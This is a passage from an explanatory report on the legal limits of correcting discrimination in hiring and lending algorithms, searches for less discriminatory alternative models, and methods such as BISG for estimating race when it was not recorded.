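### The US limits on correcting a disparity

In the 1980s the US Department of Labor referred people to jobs using an aptitude test on which minority applicants had lower average scores. To avoid a racial disparity, it converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own racial group. For example, a raw score of 300 might put a white applicant at the 45th percentile and a Black applicant at the 83rd (Bent 2020, *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*). A National Academies committee recommended that score adjustments continue in some form.

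Congress banned them in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Employers may not adjust the scores of "employment related tests", or use different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even if group-specific scoring would be more accurate. Bent imagines a fire department whose written exam predicts success well only for white candidates, and whose field test predicts it well only for others. Weighting the two parts differently by race would still violate Title VII. (Courts have accepted different physical fitness standards for men and women, such as 30 push-ups and 14.)

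In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion test after seeing that all ten candidates eligible for eight lieutenant posts were white. The city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a claim. The Court added that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all races while designing it.

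Xiang and Raji describe two readings of *Ricci*. Some computer scientists and lawyers have feared that it forbids correcting a model after finding bias. Others think the decision depended on the time and money the firefighters had spent preparing, which rarely has a parallel in automated hiring. The second reading better fits the Court's remarks about design.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) made race-conscious choices harder to defend. Harvard and the University of North Carolina had treated race as one factor among many in admissions. The Supreme Court held this unlawful, partly because places are limited, so favoring some applicants because of race disadvantages others. The ruling concerned the Constitution and Title VI, not Title VII, but jobs are limited too, so a rejected applicant can make a similar argument against an employer.

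### Is using race in design a form of discrimination?

Bent thinks that adding a race-aware fairness constraint to a hiring model is, on its face, disparate treatment, because a person instructs the computer to take race into account. Under *Ricci*, a benevolent purpose does not change that. A rejected applicant could prove causation by showing that the program selects her once the constraint is removed.

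The employer would then need a justification, and the one in *Ricci* may not help. If the uncorrected model predicts performance well, the employer probably has a good defence to a disparate impact claim, so it would have no strong basis for expecting to lose one. Bent instead relies on older Supreme Court cases that allow voluntary affirmative action under Title VII, and concludes that race-aware constraints can be lawful on this basis. Such a plan must address a marked imbalance in the workforce, avoid unnecessary harm to other workers, and end once it has achieved its purpose. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, look for a similar justification for public bodies in cases that let a government remedy its own past discrimination.

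Kim objects to these scholars' starting point, because awareness of race is not discrimination in itself. Employers may lawfully advertise more widely to attract minority applicants, for example. Whether a design discriminates depends on how and when the designer uses race. She also doubts Bent's test for causation, because there is no single correct model to compare with. Removing one person from the training data can change the result for someone else, and applicants have no right to be assessed by any particular model. Hellman likewise argues that the law restricts the use of protected characteristics less than many designers assume.

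Kim's argument is persuasive for repairing bad data or choosing a better label, but less so for imposing a numerical constraint. A developer who trains models with and without the constraint, and saves both, creates the comparison Bent describes. Kim also wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions* and relied partly on earlier admissions cases that allowed race as one factor.

Her distinction between awareness and classification still has some support. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld race-neutral admissions rules at a selective Virginia high school, even though the school board had wanted more diversity. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

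### Four common corrections

Reweighting changes how much each training record counts. In the opening example, 45% of all applicants are qualified. A common method gives each qualified member of B a weight of 45 ÷ 30, or 1.5, and each qualified member of A a weight of 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. The model then learns from data in which the groups appear equally qualified.

Kim considers it lawful to collect more data on a group or to discard supervisors' ratings that understate Black workers' productivity, because the employer is removing an unfairness and does not use race to decide about any later applicant. The weights in the example are riskier because they erase the gap whether or not it came from biased ratings. An employer should have evidence of a fault in the data before using the weights.

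Constraining training means searching for the most accurate model that also meets a fairness condition, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The program uses race or sex during training, but the finished model doesn't need either. Vendors of hiring software advertise this, but it doesn't settle whether the correction is legal. For example, a model without sex as an input might select more women by favoring applicants who took career breaks, which would help men who took one and hurt women who did not. Kim considers the legality of such automatic corrections uncertain, and thinks the risk is greatest when the aim seems to be proportional results for their own sake. The model is easier to defend if there is a substantive reason for each change.

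Removing proxies is often safer. Kim sees no problem with dropping an irrelevant feature, such as high school activities, because of its racial effect. But using racial data to find proxies in order to exclude a group would plainly be disparate treatment.

Removing proxies may achieve little, because other variables carry the same information. The US housing department once proposed to protect housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they used no protected characteristics or close proxies. Xiang (2022) notes that the final rule dropped the language on algorithms, and that machine-learning researchers widely regard excluding such inputs as naive. Excluding them can even do harm, because a reoffending score that ignores sex can overstate the risk for women, as with COMPAS. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Wisconsin has used sex-specific tools for this reason.

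Setting a different threshold for each group is the most direct correction and the hardest to defend. An employer that lowered the cut-off for group B until 48 people passed would be using group membership to decide who passes. Bent argues that the 1991 ban doesn't cover such a model, because Congress was concerned with aptitude tests and a model that reads CVs isn't a test. That reading is plausible but a poor basis for a compliance policy. Kim agrees that the ban might not apply, but expects group-specific cut-offs to be unlawful if they aim at fixed proportions. The 1991 ban does not apply to lending, but ECOA's prohibition on disparate treatment creates much the same risk there.

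Some designers would use race or sex as an input for a different reason, because the same fact can mean different things in different groups. In Kim's example, housing stability might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants. A model that used race as an input could then be more accurate for both groups. Kim thinks there are strong arguments that this is lawful, but a court would have to accept that an individual's race affected the prediction without disadvantaging him because of it. After *Students for Fair Admissions*, few employers would be wise to risk a lawsuit over such a model.

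### Positive action in the EU and the UK

Positive action is the European term for measures that help a disadvantaged group. EU law allows it within limits. In *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. It accepted a similar preference in *Marschall* (1997) because the employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a post to a less qualified woman.

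A lower threshold for women would therefore be hard to defend in an EU hiring system. Software that automatically broke every tie in favour of women would also be open to challenge, because nobody would consider each man individually. Using sex as an input to improve accuracy is no safer, since accuracy does not excuse direct discrimination. Repairing faulty training data seems less risky, because it can be done without treating any applicant less favourably on grounds of sex, although the Court does not appear to have decided such a case.

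The Equality Act lets employers in Great Britain take proportionate steps to help disadvantaged or under-represented groups, such as targeted training. In recruitment, they may prefer a candidate from such a group only if she is as qualified as her rival, and they may not have a general policy of doing so. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 candidates as equally qualified after an interview and then favoured some from under-represented groups. A tool that put scores of 70 to 79 in one band and used ethnicity to break ties would be open to the same objection.

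Both US and UK law treat disability differently from other protected characteristics. An employer may have to give a disabled applicant extra time on a test, and a non-disabled applicant can't claim disability discrimination because of it. A tool that required identical treatment for every protected characteristic would get this wrong.

### Three uses of protected data

Compliance software should keep three uses of protected data separate. The first is measurement, such as comparing selection rates by race, which does not change anyone's result. Kim cites a US court that used similar reasoning to reject a constitutional challenge to racial questions in the census. Whether the organisation has permission to hold the data is a separate matter.

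Using data on race and sex to choose between models carries more legal risk, even if none of the models uses either as an input. The software should record which models the employer compared, what the employer was trying to achieve, and why it preferred the model it chose. Training a model under a fairness constraint is also a way of choosing between models, but the program does it automatically. The record should therefore include any numerical target.

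The greatest legal risk comes from using data on protected characteristics, such as race or sex, to make decisions about individuals, whether as an input, to set different cut-offs for different groups, or to break ties. Analysts can keep this data in a separate file for testing, and engineers can block the live system from reading it. If the live system needs such data, for example to give a disabled applicant more time, the software should require a named person to record the legal basis before anyone turns that function on.

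## How can software search for a less discriminatory alternative?

At the third step of a US disparate impact claim, applicants can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. When the challenged practice is a model, anyone with the training data can look for an alternative by training other models and comparing them.

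### Why alternatives often exist

The warehouse tool advanced 45 of 60 capable men, 30 of 60 capable women, and 5 of the 40 unsuitable applicants of each sex. It made 55 mistakes on 200 applicants, and its impact ratio was 0.70. Another model might advance 40 of the capable men, 35 of the capable women, and 5 unsuitable applicants of each sex. It would also make 55 mistakes, but its impact ratio would be 0.89. An employer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the warehouse tool.

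Many models can reach nearly the same accuracy while making different predictions about individuals, and sometimes about whole groups. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the order in which the program reads the records, and changing one can change who gets selected.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measured how much a firm could reduce disparities by retraining alone. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 slightly different versions on the *Adult* census data, drew up to 100 at random, kept the one with the smallest gap in selection rates, and checked it on fresh data. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the gap was about one percentage point smaller than average, and the model also predicted slightly better. For a single decision tree, the gap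 was 4.5 points smaller. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records and a small initial gap, the search did not reliably reduce the gap. Retraining takes little computation, but gains of this size would not repair a severe disparity.

A firm might object that its groups differ in qualifications, so some disparity is unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues calculate when that is true. They score a model by the share of qualified people it selects, minus λ times the share of unqualified people it selects, where λ reflects how costly the second mistake is. A selection with no disparity at all can match the present model if the present model scores no higher than:

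U* = 1 − min(n₁ ÷ n₊, λ × n₂ ÷ n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group that are qualified, with the higher share first. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B were qualified, so with λ = 1 the limit is 0.73. A screen with 20% error rates for both groups scores 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, well below the limit.

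The formula requires knowing in advance who is qualified, so it does not show that a usable model exists, but it refutes the defence that different qualification rates always rule out improvement.

### A search, step by step

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month, 8,000 from white applicants and 2,000 from Black applicants. It approves the half with the best scores, and 4.0% of the approved borrowers default. The approval rate for Black applicants is 0.72 times the rate for white applicants.

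The lender should choose the business measure and set the loss it will tolerate before anyone sees the candidates. Here the measure is the default rate among approved borrowers, and the lender will accept a rate of up to 4.1%.

Next it generates candidates. Most of the lenders Black and colleagues interviewed relied on "drop-one" analysis, which means removing one variable at a time and retraining. This works poorly for complex models, and one engineer called it an old-school method that no longer works. A few firms trained thousands of candidates with different variables and settings, then chose the fairest whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes searching across different types of model as well as within one type, using mortgage lending as its case study. The online lender Upstart describes another method in Upstart's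 *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*. In adversarial debiasing, a second model tries to guess each applicant's group from the first model's output, and the developer adjusts the first model to make guessing harder. (Using group data during training carries its own legal risk.)

| Model | How the lender made it | Default rate | Impact ratio, data used for the search | Impact ratio, held-out data |
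|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | – | 4.0% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| A | Removed one variable | 4.3% | 0.74 | Not tested |
| B | Retrained from a new random start | 4.0% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| C | Changed the settings | 4.1% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| D | Added a fairness constraint | 4.6% | 0.90 | Not tested |

The lender then plots default rates against impact ratios. It can discard A because C has fewer defaults and a smaller disparity. D exceeds the tolerated loss, but it belongs in the record because a court might set a different tolerance.

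B and C remain. B looks better on the data used for the search, but it loses most of its advantage on held-out data (records not used in training or selection), while C keeps nearly all of its gain. If the lender had compared dozens of finalists on the held-out data, it would need another untouched set to measure the winner reliably.

Switching to C would mean approving about 60 more Black applicants and 60 fewer white applicants a month, with about five more defaults. Finally, the lender records what it tried, what it chose and why. One interviewee said the memo that lenders prepare for regulators lists the model's variables, its performance and the test results, along with any viable alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them.

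### An exhaustive search of simple models

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, replaced trial and error with a systematic search. They considered linear models, which give each variable a weight, add up the results and approve anyone above a cut-off. Their program finds the weights that:

minimise the gap between groups in false negative rates,

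subject to FNR ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂

FNR is the share of people refused among those who would repay, and FPR is the share approved among those who would default. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the current model's rates, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the losses in accuracy the lender will tolerate. Most training methods replace these counts of mistakes with smoother formulas that are easier to optimise. Gillis and colleagues used the counts themselves, so their program can prove it has found the best linear model for the data. It did so in 14 of 18 audits, each limited to one hour.

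The 18 audits covered three public datasets, two types of present model and three situations: ordinary lending, stricter lending, and a market where fewer people repay. The researchers used 60% of each dataset to train the present model, 20% to search for an alternative and 20% to test it. They found a less discriminatory model in every audit, and in 15 the gap was still smaller on the test data.

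In one audit of credit data from the scoring company FICO, the gap between people with thin credit files and everyone else fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3 on the search data, and from 10.2 to 2.3 on the test data. The audit did not measure a gap by race or sex.

The limits on business losses held up much less well than the fairness gains. In all 12 audits of the two credit datasets, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters on the test data than the current model did. In one audit of the German data, that share rose from 34% to 62%, which no lender would accept. The search there had only about 200 records. A tool that rechecked only the disparity on the test data would have missed the problem.

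### Can anyone prove that no alternative exists?

If Gillis and colleagues' program exhausts the possibilities, it proves that no linear model would do better on that dataset. Another type of model, or a linear model with a new variable, might do better.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, for models in general, deciding whether a less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method always gives a quick answer for large problems. They also show that a firm with full information about its applicants can efficiently get very close to the least discriminatory model. The NP-hardness result is therefore a weak defence for firms if the law counts only alternatives that reduce the disparity by some minimum amount.

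Real firms have only samples, so a rule can do well on the available data and still be useless for choosing future applicants. For example, the applicants' expert could propose a rule that selects every qualified person in the company's development data and everyone in the later data. That rule is perfectly accurate on the first set and shows no disparity on the second. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative as a model that one can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original on new people, with a significantly smaller disparity. Two models of the same type are fairly easy to compare on a good dataset, but a simple regression and a large neural network are harder to compare because the network can fit quirks of the old data that will not recur.

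Lenders also see repayment only for the people they approved, so nobody knows exactly how an alternative would have performed on the people they refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for this situation. The test assumes that no alternative exists and rejects that assumption only if the evidence is strong enough. This suits a claim in which the applicants bear the burden of proof. But a lender may pass only because it has few records, so passing does not prove that no alternative exists.

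### Models that look fair only on the test data

A researcher who runs many analyses and reports the one that reached statistical significance is "p-hacking". *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes the same problem in discrimination testing, where a firm compares many models and picks the one that looks fairest on a particular sample, either deliberately or because it doesn't know better.

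Researchers trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using the toolkit Fairlearn to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one division |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
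| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression had by far the largest gap on average but the smallest on the division in the last column. A firm that reported only that division could present logistic regression as its least discriminatory model.

The gap can also widen when a model is used in a new place. When the researchers trained a logistic regression on data from Boston's Suffolk County, the gap was 8.7% there and 30.6% in a more rural area nearby. A lender that expands into a new region should therefore retest its model on local applicants.

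Firms can also mislead by testing a model on many fairness metrics and publishing only the favourable results, which *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes. The simplest protection is to name the metric, the groups and the comparison pool before the search begins.

Black, Gillis and Hall recommend repeating tests on different divisions of the data, reporting the uncertainty, and keeping a log of every analysis. They also suggest that regulators test models on data the firm has never seen. If developers can submit models often enough, they can tune them even to a secret test set, so the regulator would have to refresh the data.

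One lender in the interviews already limits how often its developers can run an internal bias estimator. The lender worried that a developer who ran the estimator 150 times could work out the demographic data it keeps from developers. The limit also makes d-hacking harder.

### How much loss must a firm accept?

US agencies have been inconsistent about how much extra cost a firm must accept to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. According to Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, the housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said that an alternative would not fail simply because it cost somewhat more. In two cases about car loans, the CFPB identified alternatives to letting dealers mark up interest rates, although each would have cost the lender some revenue.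 *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) infers that regulators sometimes expected lenders to give up some income. For employment, however, the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion would require an alternative to be equally effective, including on cost.

Courts have not resolved the matter either. Gillis and colleagues note that lending cases rarely reach the third step and that enforcement actions usually settle first.

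Companies have mostly set their own limits on how much performance a model can lose, and some accept no loss at all. One vendor told Black and colleagues that developers would treat a change of 0.000001 in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, as "meaningfully different", though such a change is far too small to matter to the business. Another vendor pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. A lender could answer that retraining eventually repairs the slip, while a loss accepted to reduce a disparity would be permanent. Even so, it makes little sense to set a tolerance smaller than the ordinary variation between two retrainings of the same model.

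If the lender in the invented example loses $10,000 on each default, C's smaller disparity would cost it about $50,000 a month. Software can show that figure to a judge or an executive, who must decide whether the cost is reasonable.

### Who has to search?

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that firms using algorithms for housing, jobs and credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models and adopt them. Their argument rests on model multiplicity, the existence of different models that are equally accurate at the same task. If a reasonable effort would find an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, they see little sense in calling the firm's current model "necessary". They would therefore consider the search at the second step, as part of the firm's justification, and they cite decades of legal authorities that sometimes considered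 alternatives at that step.

The practical case for making the firm search for a less discriminatory alternative is strong, because the firm has the data and the engineers, while a rejected applicant may not even know which model made the decision. The legal case is harder under Title VII. The statute leaves the third step, showing that such an alternative exists, to the applicants, and it applies when an employer "refuses" to adopt the alternative. It is hard to see how an employer could refuse a model that nobody has proposed. Courts might still accept that an employer who never looked has failed to prove necessity, but the statute does not clearly establish this.

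EU law comes closer to such a duty. The employer has to show that its rule is necessary, and a rule is not necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the aim. The employer therefore has to address alternatives in its defence, and the claimant need not train a rival model. In *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters placed out of reach, the Court of Justice pointed to evidence that other Bulgarian suppliers had found different ways to prevent tampering. It added that even if nothing else worked as well, the national court had to consider whether the harm was out of proportion to the aim. An EU employer may thus have to use a somewhat less accurate model, or none, where the Office of Legal Counsel would let a US employer keep the more accurate one.

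An employer who has searched for a less discriminatory model and kept the results will find it easier to prove necessity than one who can only say that the present model predicts well. The directives do not, however, require an employer to train 100 models.

### When can the search stop?

Someone can always train one more model, so critics have worried that a duty to search would never end. Hays and colleagues treat this as a question of cost. Before starting, the firm states what it costs to train another model (c) and what a given reduction in disparity is worth to it (b). It may stop when:

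expected further reduction in disparity ≤ c ÷ b

If training a model costs $500 and the firm values a one-point reduction in disparity at $50,000, it stops once the expected gain from training another model falls below 0.01 points. The firm doesn't know the expected gain, so the method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that is very probably correct. The firm can show this limit to a court or to its own compliance team.

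In tests on public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several tests the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models. This largely resolves the concern that the search would be endless, at least for retraining. The certificate covers only the training procedure that the firm chose to repeat, so it doesn't show what new variables or a better label might achieve. A firm could also stop early by choosing a low value for b, so a regulator has reason to ask how the firm set it.

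### Does a rejected model count against the firm?

A firm that tests 100 models and keeps one has a record of 99 others, some of which may turn out to be less discriminatory. Some scholars would hold this against the firm. Laufer and colleagues disagree, because even a firm that searches honestly will often miss the least discriminatory model. In their experiment, which retrained random forests on resampled data, the model that looked least discriminatory during selection had the smallest disparity on fresh data only 37% of the time.

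A firm may choose at random between two models that look identical during development, then learn a year later from records of real applicants that the other model would have produced a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues think the development data are the fairer basis for judging whether the firm did something wrong, while the later data are more useful for deciding what it should do next. A court could follow this distinction by not blaming the firm for its first choice but ordering it to switch.

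This reasoning should not protect a firm that saw a clearly better model within its own tolerance and rejected it without a good reason. Firms know that records of such decisions are dangerous, and one lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing the law doesn't require could add to a firm's legal risk. A rule that kept honest searches from being used as evidence of wrongdoing would make firms more willing to keep full records.

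### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student lender, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains that Earnest used models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. The attorney general alleged that the company had failed to reduce the risk of harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

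*Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations*, in National Law Review, reports allegations that the lender poorly oversaw its models and staff decisions to override them, failed to assess either for discriminatory effects, and used inputs that may have disproportionately harmed some applicants. A search confined to the models would have missed the alleged problems with staff overrides.

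Earnest must maintain a detailed governance structure, take steps to reduce the risk of unfair lending, and report regularly to the state on its compliance, according to DLA Piper and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). It can hardly meet those duties without testing its models. A settlement doesn't prove a violation or set a precedent, but other lenders in Massachusetts can see from this one what the attorney general expects.

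The case relied on state consumer protection law as well as ECOA, so a similar case could still proceed after the CFPB's 2026 rule. It is much less clear whether lenders have kept searching since that rule. Black and colleagues conducted their interviews before it, and one lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

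## How can anyone test for bias when protected characteristics were not recorded?

Every test described so far requires knowing each applicant's group, and companies often don't know it. Chien and colleagues list missing group data among five problems that stand out in the US enforcement actions they studied.

In US lending, protected characteristics go unrecorded mainly because of the law. Regulation B generally bars lenders from collecting an applicant's race or ethnicity, except for mortgages, where another statute requires it (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). The ban makes it harder for a credit card company to discriminate, but also to find out whether it does. Lenders may still ask applicants to volunteer this information if they use it only to check compliance (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*).

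The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using special category data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European employer can usually compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups. The UK has the same categories. Its Data Protection Act 2018 adds an exception for monitoring equality of opportunity or treatment, but the exception doesn't cover decisions about a particular person.

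Even when a company may ask, applicants may decline to answer, perhaps because they fear the answer will count against them. (New York City's hiring audits leave people of unknown race or sex out of the ratios.)

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) is the standard US method for estimating race when it was not recorded. The CFPB used it in a series of car loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and Chen and colleagues report that it supported a $98 million penalty against a major car lender. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have also considered letting insurers infer race statistically when they test their models.

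The method combines two tables from the US Census. One gives the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group that lives in each area:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the area. The sum in the denominator runs over all the groups, so the probabilities add up to 1.

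Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. Her census area holds 0.02% of all Black residents of the country and 0.005% of all white residents. Then:

Black: 0.6 × 0.0002 = 0.00012

white: 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.00002

probability that she is Black = 0.00012 ÷ 0.00014 = 0.86

The estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.86 because a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the area. The area need not be mostly Black for this to happen. With 2020 Census population totals, these shares would mean about 8,000 Black residents and 9,600 white ones.

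BISG assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. That is often untrue. Relatives who share a surname may live near each other, and Chinese and Vietnamese Americans, whom the Census tables put in the same group, tend to have different surnames and live in different places.

Rare surnames are another problem. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) reports that the tables the Census Bureau released in April 2026 cover 156,620 surnames and about 90% of the population. For anyone else, the usual software relies on the make-up of the area. If the applicant's surname were unlisted, this would lower the estimate from 0.86 to 0.46. In voter files from North Carolina and Florida, the list lacked the surnames of 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters, compared with 6 to 11% of white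 voters. Dasanaike and Imai reduce the problem by training a model to recognise similarities between rare names and listed ones.

Most other countries have no table of race by surname. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with short lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write, and obtained accurate probabilities of religious sect for voters in Lebanon. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) uses language models to infer ethnicity directly. These methods could make estimation technically possible in Europe, but the GDPR still restricts it. The regulation covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, so a company that estimates its applicants' ethnicity probably needs the same permission as one that asks applicants for it.

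### How often are the estimates wrong?

Xin and colleagues estimated the race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters using a version of BISG that also uses first names, and assigned each voter to the most likely group. The assigned group matched the voter's self-reported race for 81% of voters overall, but much less often for some groups.

| Self-reported group | Voters with the right label | Voters labelled white | Share of people given the group's label who belong to it |
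|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 91% | 86% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 13% | 74% |
| Black | 65% | 32% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 21% | 67% |

The second and fourth columns are easy to confuse. Xin and colleagues say Black voters were classified with 73.9% accuracy, but that figure is the share of people labelled Black who are Black. Nearly a third of the Black voters in the file were labelled white. An auditor who wants to know how many Black applicants a test would misclassify needs the second column.

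These errors also depend on where people live. Dasanaike and Imai find that standard BISG overestimates the white share of voters in wealthy areas, so a Black applicant in a rich suburb is especially likely to be classified as white.

### Two ways to distort a disparity

Assigning each person to the likeliest group makes the groups more alike within any one area, because each contains members of the other. Chasalow and colleagues show that, if the outcome doesn't depend on a person's name once race and area are known:

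estimated gap = true gap × (1 − m₁ − m₂)

For Black and white applicants, m₁ is the share of those labelled white who are Black, and m₂ is the share of those labelled Black who are white. If an area had the same error rates as North Carolina's Black and white voters overall, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.6 points.

When the data cover several areas, labelling people by the majority group in their neighbourhood can exaggerate a gap. Chen and colleagues imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one with 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who labels applicants by neighbourhood would count everyone approved as A and everyone rejected as B, and report a gap of 100 points.

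The alternative is to weight people by probability. Each applicant from the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, which gives the correct answer in this case. This method fails if the lender treats members of A and B from the same neighbourhood differently. The first and third rows below use Chen and colleagues' examples, and the second uses another invented example.

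| Lending policy | True gap (A minus B) | Gap with likeliest-group labels | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighbourhood matters | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| A favoured: 80% of A and 60% of B approved in the rich neighbourhood, 40% and 20% in the poor one | 36 points | 48 | 19 |
| B favoured: 70% of A and 80% of B approved in the rich neighbourhood, 20% and 30% in the poor one | 10 points | 46 | 18 |

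Weighting assigns both groups the average approval rate of their neighbourhood. In the second row, it therefore misses about half of the gap, the part that comes from treating members of B worse than their neighbours from A. A lender that treated them worse might be liable for disparate treatment, so weighting understates the disparity in one of the cases that matter most to a regulator.

Chen and colleagues found both kinds of error in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, by comparing race estimated from location alone with reported race. Labels overstated the racial gaps in approval, and weighting understated them. Some analysts label only people whose probability exceeds a threshold and drop the rest. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applications dropped from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. Users who can adjust the threshold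 after seeing the result can therefore change the measured disparity.

More recently, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors*, found that BISG's errors reduced the measured racial gap in small-business loan approval by 43%. The reduction was larger for traditional lenders than for financial technology firms, so the errors could also mislead a regulator comparing lenders. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) explains that the 43% estimate used weighting and took image-based probabilities of race as its benchmark. The true understatement could differ if those probabilities were also inaccurate.

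Regression estimates can also be wrong when each person is labelled with their likeliest racial group. Xin and colleagues matched their voters to average car insurance premiums by postal area, age and sex. Using self-reported race, they found that Black drivers faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white drivers. With likeliest-group labels, the estimate rose to $3.42. Mixing up the groups would by itself have reduced it to $1.71, but the labelling errors were related to local prices, which pushed the estimate up. For Asian drivers, the labels reduced the estimated gap from $2.04 to $1.77. An analyst without the true data could not tell whether a particular estimate was too high or too low.

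*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) offers a correction that makes better use of surnames. It assumes that a surname has no effect on the outcome among people of the same race, in the same place and with the same other recorded characteristics. In a test on North Carolina voters, the method cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption is plausible for a credit model that does not use names, but much less so for a recruiter who reads them on CVs and may react to how foreign they sound.

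### Reporting a range

An analyst can also report the full range of disparities consistent with the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) derives the limits of that range for several fairness metrics, and the simplest case needs only arithmetic.

The lender that favours A approves 74 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood. Of those applicants, 70 belong to A and 30 to B, so between 4 and 30 of the people approved must belong to B. In the poor neighbourhood it approves 26 people, any number of whom could belong to B. The approval rate for B is therefore between 4% and 56%. Since the lender approves 100 people in total, the rate for A is between 96% and 44%, and the gap could be anything from 92 points in A's favour to 12 points in B's favour.

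The true gap of 36 points lies within that range, but so does no gap at all. If the neighbourhoods were more segregated, with 95 members of one group and 5 of the other, the same approval figures would narrow the range to between 38 and 58 points in A's favour. The range is useful partly because it shows when location is simply too weak a clue. (It takes the make-up of each neighbourhood as known, so errors in the census data or a small sample would widen it.)

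Real data can produce an estimated range for a disparity that is narrow enough to act on. The US tax authority doesn't record race or use it to choose whom to audit, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that it audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others. Even the lower figure is a severe disparity, so the search for its cause can begin before anyone settles the exact number.

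### Surveys, linkage and encrypted computation

Asking people about their characteristics is the most direct method, and often the only practical one for disability or sexual orientation, which surnames don't reveal. But asking after the decision can distort the result. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, then surveys them all. If 80% of successful applicants in each group reply but only 40% of rejected ones do, the selection rates among those who reply are 67% and 57%. The impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.86, so the disparity looks smaller than it was. Asking everyone before the decision avoids this error, though people may still decline to answer for other reasons.

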